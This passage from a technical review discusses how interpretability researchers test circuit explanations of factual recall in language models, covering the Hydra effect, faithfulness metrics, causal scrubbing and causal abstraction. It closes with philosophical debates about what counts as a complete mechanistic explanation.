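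A more serious doubt is whether the model uses the alternative paths at all without an intervention. Hochman and colleagues say this is unclear, and that the deeper paths could be remnants of training. Where the paths end also depends on the intervention. In a variant of the experiment, the skipped layers received the most recent vector from the path instead of one from a different subject. The path lengths barely changed, but in Llama the alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information about another subject forces the model to compute the answer earlier.

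There is clearer evidence that models compensate for damage during factual recall. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of single attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they did this to middle layers, later layers made up for about 70 percent of the loss in the answer's logit. If a layer contributed 2 to the logit of "France", replacing its output would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Some of the compensation came from later attention layers, which contributed more after the damage. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit but lowered it less after the damage.

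Wang and colleagues suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They leave open whether an answer should be attributed to the component that acts in the intact model or to those that compensate for its loss.

### How the ablation changes the score

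F(C) depends on what the experimenter does to everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or entire paths from input to output
- which values to put in their place
- which token positions to change
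- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each made a different combination of choices. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's score under the original choices, but other reasonable combinations gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. Miller and colleagues point out that if Wang and colleagues had seen such scores, they would have been much less confident in the circuit and might have found a different one.

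The result also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 2 on both. Averaging the scores first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200 percent, which average to 125 percent. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher results for Wang and colleagues' circuit.

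The example also shows that an average can hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues report that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few, it recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's score.

They also tested the factual recall circuit that the Google DeepMind team had found for athletes and their sports. Its accuracy was much lower when they replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with those from a prompt about another athlete than when they used averages. The two replacements create different tasks. Averages remove most of the information about which athlete the prompt names, so a model with every component averaged is right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. The other athlete always plays a different sport, so activations from that prompt favour a wrong answer,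 and accuracy falls to zero. This doesn't refute the DeepMind team's account, because the team was looking for where recall happens, not for a full circuit.

The Eiffel Tower circuit faces a harder test when it has to overcome activations from the Brandenburg Gate prompt than when the rest of the model's activations are replaced with averages over many landmarks. The averages also cause a problem if many of the landmarks are in France, because they would then support "France" even without the circuit.

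Replacing activations with zeros changes the task again. Zeros remove the information that the answer should be a country, which averages over prompts about the countries of landmarks preserve. A circuit tested with zeros therefore has to include the components that make the model name a country at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that one can't define the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation. A faithfulness score is informative only about the task that the ablation sets.

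Some ablations make a test useless. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a task in which a model labels sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" after seeing examples. When Gao and Gao replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages over ordinary text, the circuit lost all of its performance and did no better than a random set of heads. When they used averages over closely matched prompts, the test could distinguish the circuit from a random set.

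### Circuits that outperform the model

A circuit can also score higher than the model it is meant to explain. Gao and Gao measured how strongly Qwen3-4B prefers the right label to the wrong one, as a difference in log-probabilities. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the intact model scored 0.55. They then kept some heads and replaced the activations of the others with activations from similar prompts, at the position where the model gives its answer. The score fell by 0.28 when they kept 79 heads and rose by 0.89, to 1.44, when they kept 189.

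The score rose because many of the replaced heads normally lower the score of the label that appeared most recently. This helps prevent a bias towards that label but on balance reduces the model's preference for the right answer.

Gao and Gao describe the larger circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But by Wang and colleagues' formula it is less faithful than the smaller one, because its score differs from the model's by 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the smaller circuit. A circuit that is much more confident than the model has left out something that affects the answer, even if it performs better on the task.

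The same could easily happen with a stored fact. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lower the leading answer's score, so a circuit containing only components that favour "France" would probably be too confident. Bushnaq and colleagues' six subcomponents for "The princess lost" favoured "her" more strongly than the full model did. Comparing the circuit's probabilities for all possible next words with the full model's would penalize a circuit for being too confident as well as too weak.

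### Other definitions of completeness and minimality

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use "completeness" for how far performance collapses when the circuit is removed. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons to be active in each MLP layer at a time, so that each neuron would have a more specific role. For a single prompt, they define

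faithfulness = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

completeness = P(model without the circuit) / P(full model)

where P is the probability of the model's answer. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, so the model still gave "eat" a probability of about 0.2 without it.

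This corresponds to only one of the comparisons that Wang and colleagues require, the one where K is the whole circuit. It can miss a backup that the full set of comparisons would find. Suppose that attention heads S carry information about the tower to the last position, and that the model answers "France" if S is intact together with either A or B. Removing the circuit {S, A} from the model destroys the answer, because B can't work without S, so the circuit is perfect by Korznikov and colleagues' measure. But if we remove only A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still answers "France" through B. Any circuit that contains a component shared by all the paths will pass the collapse test for the same reason.

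In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) calls this kind of collapse "necessity" and uses "minimality" for the number of connections in a circuit. One of his circuits is for prompts such as "The capital of France is" in GPT-2 small. He says nobody had published a sparse circuit for this form of factual recall. An automated search found a circuit with 753 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections and a faithfulness of 0.84 out of 1. Removing these connections destroyed the model's ability to give the right capital. After further training, the search found a circuit with 650 connections and a faithfulness of 0.89. As with {S, A}, the collapse doesn't show that the circuit includes every route to the answer.

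| Work | What "complete" means | What "minimal" means |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Circuit and model match after every removal | Each component matters after some removal |
| Hochman and colleagues | Not defined | No layer can go without losing the answer |
| Korznikov and colleagues | The answer disappears without the circuit | Not defined |
| Khadka | Not defined | The circuit has few connections |

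These differences can change which circuit qualifies. In the two-path example, {A} is minimal if "minimal" means irreducible or small, but {A, B} is the circuit that meets all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria.

Results from Gao and Gao show why a definition of minimality needs to consider removing heads in combination. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, removing any one of the 288 heads they tested changed the score by at most 0.12, but removing 24 of the brake heads together raised it by 1.90. Testing heads one at a time would therefore suggest that the brake heads hardly matter. Gao and Gao did not run the test that Wang and colleagues propose, which removes each head after others have already been removed.

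### When the behaviour is a single fact

Wang and colleagues could average F over many sentences because their task has a rule that works for any two names. A stored fact has only one subject and one answer, which makes some parts of the evaluation easier and others harder.

In Llama, the average primary path has about five layers besides the embedding, which makes it easier to test every subset. Five layers have 32 subsets, so a researcher could compare the circuit with the model in 64 runs of a prompt instead of searching millions of subsets for the worst case. With a single prompt, errors on different examples also can't cancel out.

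But a circuit can be faithful on one prompt for the wrong reason. A circuit containing only components that favour "France" whatever the landmark could still pass on the Eiffel Tower prompt. In Wang and colleagues' task, a circuit that always favoured "Mary" would fail when the names changed. A researcher studying the Eiffel Tower can similarly test the circuit on the Brandenburg Gate prompt, where it should stop answering "France".

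Korznikov and colleagues found circuits for single prompts, but they used other texts to work out what the neurons do. One neuron in the circuit for "eat" responds to hungry characters. When they set its activation to minus five times the normal value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This effect is better evidence of the neuron's role than its membership of the circuit.

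Other phrasings and question formats provide more examples of the same fact, but averaging their scores can be misleading. If six formats have equal scores and a component matters for only one, removing that component lowers the average by at most a sixth, even if it destroys the answer in that format. Elhelo and colleagues found little overlap between the components for different formats, so it would be better to report a separate score for each format.

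The choice of components also matters more for a fact. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place and tested only attention heads. That was reasonable for a task that is mainly copying a name from the prompt, though the model could not do the task without its later MLPs. For the Eiffel Tower, the MLP layers probably contain much of the link to France, so keeping them all in place would leave that link untested. Treating each MLP layer as one component would also be too coarse, because the same few layers could form a faithful, complete and minimal circuit for both the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate.

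None of the three criteria requires a circuit to be specific to one fact. Elhelo and colleagues added that requirement when they trained their masks to leave other facts undamaged. (Khadka also tests for "specificity", but he means that a random circuit of the same size doesn't work.) But a complete circuit for the Eiffel Tower must include the heads that carry the answer to the last position, and removing those would probably damage the model's answers about many other landmarks. One way to reconcile completeness with specificity is to require the whole circuit to be complete, but only the part that links the tower to France to be specific to that fact.

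## Can causal scrubbing show that an explanation is complete?

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality all concern which components belong in a circuit. Two researchers could agree on the components that produce "France" and still disagree about what each one does. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test both which components belong and what each one does. It relies on the idea that if two prompts are the same in every respect that matters to a component, swapping the component's activations between them should leave the model's performance unchanged.

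### How the test works

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts. The first is a graph of the model's computation, where each node is a calculation and the arrows show which results feed into which. The second is a smaller graph, the interpretation, whose nodes are features a person can understand, such as a landmark's country. The third is a correspondence that matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the model. It specifies where the model represents each feature, but not how the activations encode it. Any unmatched model node counts as unimportant.

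The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference prompt at random from a dataset.
2. For each node that feeds into the output and has a match, pick a random prompt that shares the matching feature with the reference prompt. The node's activation will come from this new prompt.
3. For nodes without a match, take the activations from any prompt in the dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the nodes that feed into each matched node, using the newly chosen prompt as the reference, until the process reaches the input.
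5. Run the model on this mixture of activations and measure how well it predicts the right answer to the original reference prompt.

Averaging over many reference prompts gives the scrubbed loss. A loss measures how bad the predictions are, so lower is better. The score is

fraction recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_model is the loss of the intact model and L_random is its loss when its outputs are shuffled among the prompts. A score of 1, or 100 percent, means that the swaps did no harm on average. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100 percent.

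Making all the swaps at once is a much stricter test than making them one at a time. Redwood Research showed this with induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. For example, if a passage has mentioned "Mr. Dursley", they help the model complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley". The standard account makes separate claims about where these heads get their queries, keys and values. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, these claims recovered 51, 79 and 90 percent of the heads' contribution when tested separately, but only 35 percent when tested together. After several revisions, which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and use information from more of the first layer, the account recovered 86 percent.

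The test bears on completeness because it also replaces whatever the hypothesis leaves out. Suppose two paths both write "France", as in the previous section, and a hypothesis mentions only path A. The test would replace path B's activations with those from a run on a random landmark, such as the Brandenburg Gate. Path B would then favour "Germany", and the score would fall. But if path B is inactive unless path A fails, it will also be inactive in the Brandenburg Gate run, so leaving it out of the hypothesis does not lower the score. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether a hypothesis covers the model's normal operation, while Wang and colleagues' criterion also covers its behaviour after damage.

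### A test on brackets

In one test, Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced (like "(())") or not (like "())("). The model is right on 99.99 percent of random strings.

The researchers proposed that three attention heads are mainly responsible for the model's output. Two of them check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. The third checks that no closing bracket comes before its matching opening bracket. The researchers then added claims about how these heads get their information.

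| Hypothesis | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|
| The three heads make these checks | 93% |
| Also specifies the inputs to the first two heads | 88% |
| Also specifies the inputs to the third head | 84% |
| Specifies the inputs to all three | 72% |

Redwood Research describes the claims as reasonably but not completely accurate. It expected the score to fall as the hypothesis became more specific, because each added claim allows more swaps and so gives the hypothesis more chances to fail.

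The intact model's loss was 0.0003, the shuffled loss was 4.30 and the scrubbed loss was 1.22, which gives a score of 72 percent. About 26 percent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26 percent probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. By the same formula, its score would be 87 percent. A score of 72 percent therefore doesn't mean that the hypothesis explains about three quarters of what the model does.

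The scrubbed model was still more accurate than this program. It classified 82 percent of the strings correctly, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high because the model is very confident and the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable either. For the induction heads, the researchers replaced L_random with the loss after scrambling only those heads. That loss was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model. A few months after publication, one of the researchers commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the percentages, and suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

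### What the test would show about the Eiffel Tower

Suppose a dataset contains prompts of the form "The [landmark] is in the country of", all of which the model completes correctly. We hypothesize that after layer 15, the vector at the end of the landmark's name matters only because of the landmark's country. When the reference prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, the test can replace the vector at "Tower" with the vector at "Louvre" from another prompt, but not with one from a prompt about the Colosseum. If the hypothesis also treats the vector at "Eiffel" as unimportant, its replacement can come from a prompt about any landmark.

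If the model still answers "France", the vector at "Tower" probably carries all the information about the landmark that later layers need. But this doesn't show that the model has retrieved the country by layer 15. The vector might only identify the landmark, like the entity neurons that Yona and colleagues found. Later MLP layers would then retrieve the Louvre's country and still produce "France".

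To rule this out, the hypothesis needs the further claim that later MLP layers don't help to find the country. The test would then take their outputs from random landmarks as well.

The lookup itself is harder to test. Suppose that by layer 2 the model has combined "Eiffel" and "Tower" into a vector that identifies the landmark, and that layers 3 to 15 turn this into a vector that represents France. The relevant feature of the layer 2 vector is which landmark the prompt names. Only prompts that use another name for the tower, such as "la tour Eiffel", share this feature. If the dataset contains none, the test can only replace the tower's activations with themselves, so the hypothesis that these layers map the landmark to France will pass no matter how they do it.

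Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't check a claim about a property that no other input in the dataset shares. Adding prompts with other names for the tower would allow some swaps. These would show whether the model treats the names as equivalent, but not how it connects the tower to France.

The made-up two-neuron memory from an earlier section gives a numerical example of the same problem. The outputs of neurons A and B are 3 and −1 for the Eiffel Tower, −1 and 2 for the Louvre, 1 and −3 for the Colosseum, and −2 and 1 for the Leaning Tower. A positive total means France and a negative one means Italy. We can use accuracy instead of loss, with 50 percent as the random level.

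| Hypothesis | Swaps allowed for the Eiffel Tower | Accuracy | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two neurons together represent the country | Both outputs from the same French landmark | 100% | 100% |
| Each neuron represents the country | Each output from either French landmark | 75% | 50% |
| The neurons together identify the landmark | Only the tower with itself | 100% | 100% |

The second hypothesis does worse because some combinations give the wrong answer. For example, taking neuron A's value from the Louvre and neuron B's from the Eiffel Tower gives −1 − 1 = −2, which means Italy. The test correctly rejects a false account of how the neurons work.

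The third hypothesis passes with any numbers that give the right answers. If the outputs for the Eiffel Tower were 40 and −38 instead of 3 and −1, the score would still be 100 percent. Someone could propose this hypothesis without looking at the neurons.

Causal scrubbing can test an account of a lookup once someone proposes parts with features that several landmarks share. Suppose a researcher claims that a particular neuron only detects whether the landmark is the Eiffel Tower. This feature has the value "no" for every other landmark, so the test can swap the neuron's activations among the Louvre, the Colosseum and the rest. The swaps wouldn't change the model's answers if each fact had a dedicated neuron, but they could if the neuron also helped to store facts about other landmarks. If the answers did change, the test would reject the researcher's account.

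### What a high score can hide

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs they had written themselves, so they knew how each one worked. The method often worked well. For a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, they tried 24 hypotheses about the order. Hypotheses equivalent to the true one had almost no error, and the error grew as more steps were wrong.

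Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between methods that always give the same result. If part of a model sorts a list, the hypothesis "this part sorts a list" will pass whichever sorting method the model uses. Scheurer and colleagues don't consider the hypothesis false, but they warn that people can easily read it as a claim about a particular method. Similarly, "these layers turn the landmark into its country" may be true without explaining how they do it.

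A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a better explanation. One hypothesis about induction heads recovered 91 percent, but it left several first-layer heads untouched by the swaps. The researchers preferred the later version that recovered 86 percent, because it made a more specific claim about what those heads do.

The test also can't distinguish between features that always occur together in the dataset. If all the landmarks are in France, Italy or Germany, "only the country matters after layer 15" and "only the local language matters after layer 15" allow the same swaps and get the same score. Adding a landmark in Quebec would separate them, because the local language is French but the country is Canada.

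Features that usually occur together cause a milder version of this problem. In the bracket experiment, the first version of the hypothesis left out the check that the string starts with an opening bracket. It still recovered 88 percent, compared with 93 percent with the check included, and the lower score didn't show what was missing.

Errors can also cancel out. In another experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, a program adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is either +1 or −1. They tested the false hypothesis that this number doesn't matter, which lets the test replace it at random:

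- In a quarter of cases, +1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it correct.
- In another quarter, −1 becomes +1, which raises the error to 4.
- In the remaining half, the number stays the same and so does the error of 2.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a score of 100 percent. Scheurer and colleagues note that such cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because swaps then have more room to improve its answers. They recommend checking the results for individual inputs instead of relying on the average.

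Redwood Research also describes a problem with components that suppress an answer, which looking at individual inputs wouldn't solve. If a hypothesis leaves out late MLP layers that normally lower the score of "France", the test replaces their outputs with ones from other prompts, where they may lower the scores of other countries instead. The resulting rise in the score of "France" can hide the drop caused by wrongly leaving out another component.

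In a comment on the article by Scheurer and colleagues, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing recommended thinking of it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, and regretted having presented it simply as a test of hypotheses. If the prediction fails, something is wrong with the hypothesis. But a false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so a correct prediction doesn't prove the hypothesis.

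The same researcher suggested scoring a hypothesis by the most harmful set of swaps it allows, much as Bushnaq and colleagues later searched for harmful combinations of subcomponents. One of the article's authors replied that this would avoid their main examples of cancellation, but might be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. Scoring this way also wouldn't help with the lookup, because a hypothesis that allows no swaps has no harmful ones.

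The amount of computation required limits causal scrubbing in practice. The algorithm chooses prompts separately for each path from a node to the output, even when the paths share components. A single run testing the full bracket hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 strings. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. If information could pass either through or around each of 20 layers, there would be 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. Researchers can reduce the number of paths by grouping components, but this makes the hypothesis coarser.

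### Causal abstraction

A related approach also tests whether the answer changes when it should. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm that faithfully simplifies the model's detailed computation. They use the same theory to describe causal scrubbing and several other methods.

The main tool is the interchange intervention. Suppose the proposed algorithm finds the landmark's country and then outputs it, and a researcher matches the "country" step to the vector at "Tower" after layer 15. The researcher replaces this vector with one from the Colosseum prompt and sets "country" to Italy in the algorithm. The algorithm now outputs "Italy", and the match passes if the model also outputs "Italy".

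Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because it swaps only activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and the landmarks are in different countries. It also never compares the model's output with the interpretation's. In the bracket experiment, for example, it compared the scrubbed model's predictions with the right answers. But causal scrubbing can give different paths their own versions of the same activation, which allows some swaps that causal abstraction doesn't.

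Neither difference makes one method stricter in every case. Researchers have compared both with a third method, locally consistent abstractions, and found that each of the three accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. The methods can't be ranked by strictness, so it would be useful to know which test a hypothesis has passed as well as its score.

Interchange interventions have the same difficulty with a single lookup. A vector that only identified the Colosseum would also lead to "Italy", and the algorithm's first step, "find the country", doesn't describe how the model finds it.

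A failed test can also be misleading. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to decide which matches between model and algorithm to test. If they choose the wrong ones, they might miss an algorithm that the model uses. A test at layer 15 could fail because the model represents the country in a different layer or at a different position.

### When the mapping does the work

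One response is to automate the search for the best match. The search can also look for a mapping that translates the model's activations into the algorithm's variables, so researchers don't have to find individual neurons or directions by hand. But the more flexible the mapping, the less a successful match may reveal about the model. Sutter and colleagues (2025) ask whether causal abstraction becomes trivial if the mapping can be any function.

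The following example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the vector after layer 1 identifies the landmark but contains nothing about its country. We give each landmark a label made up of a country and a number:

| Landmark | Label |
|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (France, 1) |
| Louvre | (France, 2) |
| Colosseum | (Italy, 1) |
| Leaning Tower | (Italy, 2) |

The mapping translates each vector into its label and back. To change the Eiffel Tower's country, we replace "France" with "Italy" in its label, which gives (Italy, 1), and translate this back into a vector. This is the Colosseum's vector, so the model answers "Italy", as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm passes the test at layer 1, before the model has looked anything up, because we built the lookup into the mapping.

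An obvious reply is to restrict the mapping, for example to linear functions. This prevents it from using an arbitrary table of labels when there are many more landmarks than numbers in the vector, but usually not when there are few landmarks. If a model's vectors have 4,000 numbers, a linear function could probably fit any assignment of countries to 100 landmarks.

A better check is to fit the mapping to some landmarks and test it on others. This is a strong test for stored facts because they are largely arbitrary. A mapping fitted to the Louvre and the Colosseum can get the Eiffel Tower's location only from the tower's vector. If it outputs "France" from that vector, the model has probably already retrieved the country, or at least something closely related to it. Researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that the mapping relies on clues in the name.

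### When several explanations pass

Even with sensible restrictions, more than one explanation may pass. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that many circuits and many algorithms could satisfy the same criteria. This makes it hard to claim that any one circuit or algorithm is *the* explanation of an answer.

In some cases of this kind, the explanations are compatible. "The model finds the country" and "the model finds the city, then the country" can both be true, with the second giving more detail. But "the model finds the city, then the country" conflicts with "the model finds the country without using the city". These two could both pass a test that only swaps whole vectors between landmarks in Paris, since every such swap would lead to "France". An experimenter could tell them apart by changing only the representation of the city from Paris to Rome and seeing whether the country changes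 to Italy.

Some researchers reply that explanations should be judged by their usefulness, so uniqueness matters less. Any account that lets an engineer correct the Eiffel Tower's country without side effects might then be good enough. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this leaves open when success in one setting will carry over to another. They recommend that researchers specify three things, which for the Eiffel Tower might be:

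- **The quantity they want to know**, such as the average change in the probability of "France" when a vector from another French landmark replaces the one at "Tower".
- **The interventions they consider**, such as swaps after layer 15 between prompts with the same wording.
- **The explanations that their evidence can't distinguish**, such as one based on the country and one based on its main language.

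The third item is what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. Experiments identify this class, a set of explanations that fit the results equally well. They compare this to two pieces of iron, only one of which is magnetized. The pieces look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, an experiment that changes the city could distinguish between explanations that fit all earlier results equally well.

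On this reply, a researcher can claim a unique explanation only if the evidence supports one, but some explanations are still better than others. Whether the remaining class of explanations is small enough depends on the question. A researcher who only wants to know whether the model has retrieved the country by layer 15 may not care whether it went through "Paris" first, but the difference could be essential for someone who wants to derive "France" from the weights.

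Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of claim that need increasingly strong evidence. Associational claims concern what occurs together, such as whether a classifier can read "France" from a vector. Interventional claims concern what happens when an experimenter changes something. Counterfactual claims concern what would have happened on a particular prompt if something had been different. They argue that interpretability researchers often make a stronger kind of claim than their evidence supports. For instance, showing that ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts doesn't show that the circuit alone is responsible for that behaviour.

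Causal scrubbing provides interventional evidence, usually as an average over a dataset. An average score of 90 percent for hundreds of landmarks doesn't show that the hypothesis is right about the Eiffel Tower, which could be among the exceptions. Checking an individual case like this is easier with a language model than in most sciences, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with a single activation changed.

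A hypothesis that passes causal scrubbing on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" may fail on a multiple-choice question about the same fact, particularly if the model relies on different components there, as Elhelo and colleagues found. To extend the result to both formats, the dataset would need to include both, and the hypothesis would have to specify which activations are interchangeable between them.

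## Why do researchers disagree about whether factual recall is already explained?

Researchers disagree about how well factual recall is understood, even though they draw on largely the same experiments. In February 2026, Beckmann presented factual recall as one case of a general operation in neural networks, in which the weights "directly encode factual associations". In June 2026, Hochman and colleagues concluded that the storage and retrieval of facts are "far from being well understood". Some of these disagreements are about what the experiments show, and others are about how much an explanation has to include.

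### Three standards, three verdicts

The table shows how far research has come toward meeting each standard. Most of the evidence is about other facts, so the verdicts depend on the Eiffel Tower fact being typical.

| Standard | What it asks about the Eiffel Tower | What researchers have shown | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Which components store the link to France? | Edits to middle MLP layers change answers selectively, but edits to other layers often work too | Partly met: some components control the answer, but it is unclear whether they store the fact |
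| Algorithmic | What steps lead from "Tower" to "France"? | MLP layers add attributes to the subject's vector, and attention heads later extract the answer | Mostly met if the lookup counts as one step |
| Weight-derivation | Why do these weights favour "France" over "Italy"? | Derivations for artificial memories, and for how one model reads out athletes' sports | Not met for the lookup in a pretrained model |

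Researchers can disagree about whether recall is explained without either side making a factual mistake. Those who accept the algorithmic standard and treat the lookup as a basic step can say that recall is largely explained, while those who want a derivation from the weights can look at the same table and say that the main part of the explanation is missing.

Even if researchers agreed on a standard, they would still disagree about whether attention heads select one attribute of the tower or add up several, and whether the model uses the same store for different question formats.

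### Disputes about evidence and disputes about standards

Beckmann's view is closer to that of Hochman and colleagues than the quotations suggest. Beckmann describes factual recall as an active area of research and calls his own example idealized. His main claim is that a weight matrix can link one feature to another if directions in the residual stream represent features. In the simplest case, a single weight could link "Eiffel Tower" to "France". He adds that the features don't each need their own neuron, because a matrix can also link directions spread over many neurons.

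Hochman and colleagues ask which layers a model needs to recall a given fact, and they usually find several. They interpret this as evidence that the fact is distributed across those layers. But they also say that a necessary layer might extract part of the answer from the weights, prepare the subject's vector so that another layer can extract it, or convert the extracted information into a form the model can use. One layer could therefore do the whole lookup while the others prepare its input and convert its output, so the number of necessary layers alone doesn't show how widely the fact is distributed.

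The two mostly differ in what they ask of an explanation. Beckmann describes an operation that could account for recall, while Hochman and colleagues want to know how the operation unfolds in a real model. Part of the dispute is empirical, over whether trained models contain the concentrated links in Beckmann's example. If the ratio he proposes for telling retrieval from combination doesn't sort features into two groups, the distinction may only be a way of reading the matrices, with "no fact of the matter beyond what we find explanatorily useful". In that case, no experiment on layers could contradict the claim that the model retrieves the fact.

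Meng and colleagues and Hase and colleagues, by contrast, disagree about whether successful edits are evidence for the locations that causal tracing finds. Hochman and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall requires several transformations of the subject's vector, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, wherever the fact is stored.

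A third pair, Geva and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team that studied athletes, differ mainly in the standards they apply. In 2023, both groups published descriptions of similar steps. Geva and colleagues offered these steps as an account of recall, while the DeepMind team thought it had mostly failed to meet its ambitious goal because it could not explain how the MLP layers retrieve the right sport.

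### Parts, activities and missing arrows

Philosophers of science have long debated what a mechanistic explanation must contain. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) gave an influential answer based on examples from neurobiology and molecular biology. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a final one. In a language model, the entities could be vectors, attention heads and MLP layers, and the activities could be moving, adding and transforming information.

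Under this definition, a mechanism must include both entities and their activities. Penicillin cures pneumonia through what it does, so naming the drug does not describe the mechanism. Similarly, a list of the MLP layers that matter for "France" names the entities but not their activities. An account that meets only the localization standard is therefore not yet a mechanistic explanation by this definition.

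Machamer and colleagues represent a mechanism as a series of stages connected by arrows, where each arrow stands for an activity. A complete description leaves no gap between the stages. For the Eiffel Tower, the series might be:

name of the tower → vector that identifies the tower → vector that indicates France → "France"

Researchers know a good deal about the last arrow but much less about the middle one, the lookup. They can say roughly which layers are involved, but not how those layers get from the tower to France.

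Every explanation has to stop somewhere, though. Machamer and colleagues say explanations "bottom out" in components that a field accepts as fundamental or unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds without going into quantum physics. The stopping point depends on the field's interests and can change over time. An interpretability researcher could therefore argue that the lookup is a reasonable place to stop.

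But biologists can stop at chemical bonds partly because bonds are well understood, whereas interpretability researchers often stop at the lookup because they have been unable to go further.

Another comparison with biology shows what is missing. Machamer and colleagues use the term "mechanism schema" for an abstract description that can apply to many cases, such as the standard account of protein synthesis, in which cells use DNA to make RNA and RNA to make protein. Given a particular DNA sequence, the schema predicts the order of amino acids in the protein.

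The three-step account of recall is also a schema, and it may apply to thousands of facts. But researchers can't yet fill in the relevant weights and predict "France", as a biologist can fill in a DNA sequence and predict the protein's sequence. Using a lookup doesn't by itself make the model hard to explain, because cells also use something like a lookup table, in which each group of three bases corresponds to an amino acid or a signal to stop. Biologists can explain a protein's sequence because they know how to read that table.

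### Sketches and possible mechanisms

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), calls an incomplete description of a mechanism a "sketch". What he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", can hide its gaps. A filler term is harmless if a known process can replace it, as with "coding" in DNA, but it misleads people who forget that they don't know what process it stands for.

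"Store", "retrieve" and "enrich" can all be filler terms. Geva and colleagues gave enrichment a measurable definition, so the claim that it happens can be tested, but the definition describes what the MLP layers achieve, not how they do it.

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, give a more extreme example. Saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue" only repeats that it makes people sleep. Saying that the model answers "France" because it has stored the fact has the same problem under the definition used here, because a stored fact is one that the model can produce without being told it.

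Craver also distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe mechanisms that could produce a behaviour, from how-actually models, which describe the one that does. The memories constructed by Nichani and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues are how-possibly models of recall in large language models. The account by Ravfogel and colleagues comes closer to a how-actually model for the small transformers they tested it on.

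A model of the first kind can predict accurately without being a model of the second kind. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical signal in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations predict many electrical properties of many kinds of neuron, but Hodgkin and Huxley denied that they had explained the signal. Craver thinks they denied it because they had only a sketchy understanding of the mechanism.

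Similarly, the linear formula by Hernandez and colleagues predicts many of a model's answers, but it summarizes the combined effect of many later layers without describing what each one does.

### Does more detail make a better explanation?

Siegel and Craver defend a requirement that Kaplan and Craver proposed in 2011: a model that explains how something works must reveal some details of the underlying mechanism. It doesn't have to reveal all of them, and adding more doesn't automatically improve it. Critics have accused mechanists of holding a stronger view, that the best explanation would include every detail, in this case every weight. That view might seem to follow if gaps make an explanation incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that he is committed to it and points out that an ideally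 complete explanation would often be unwieldy.

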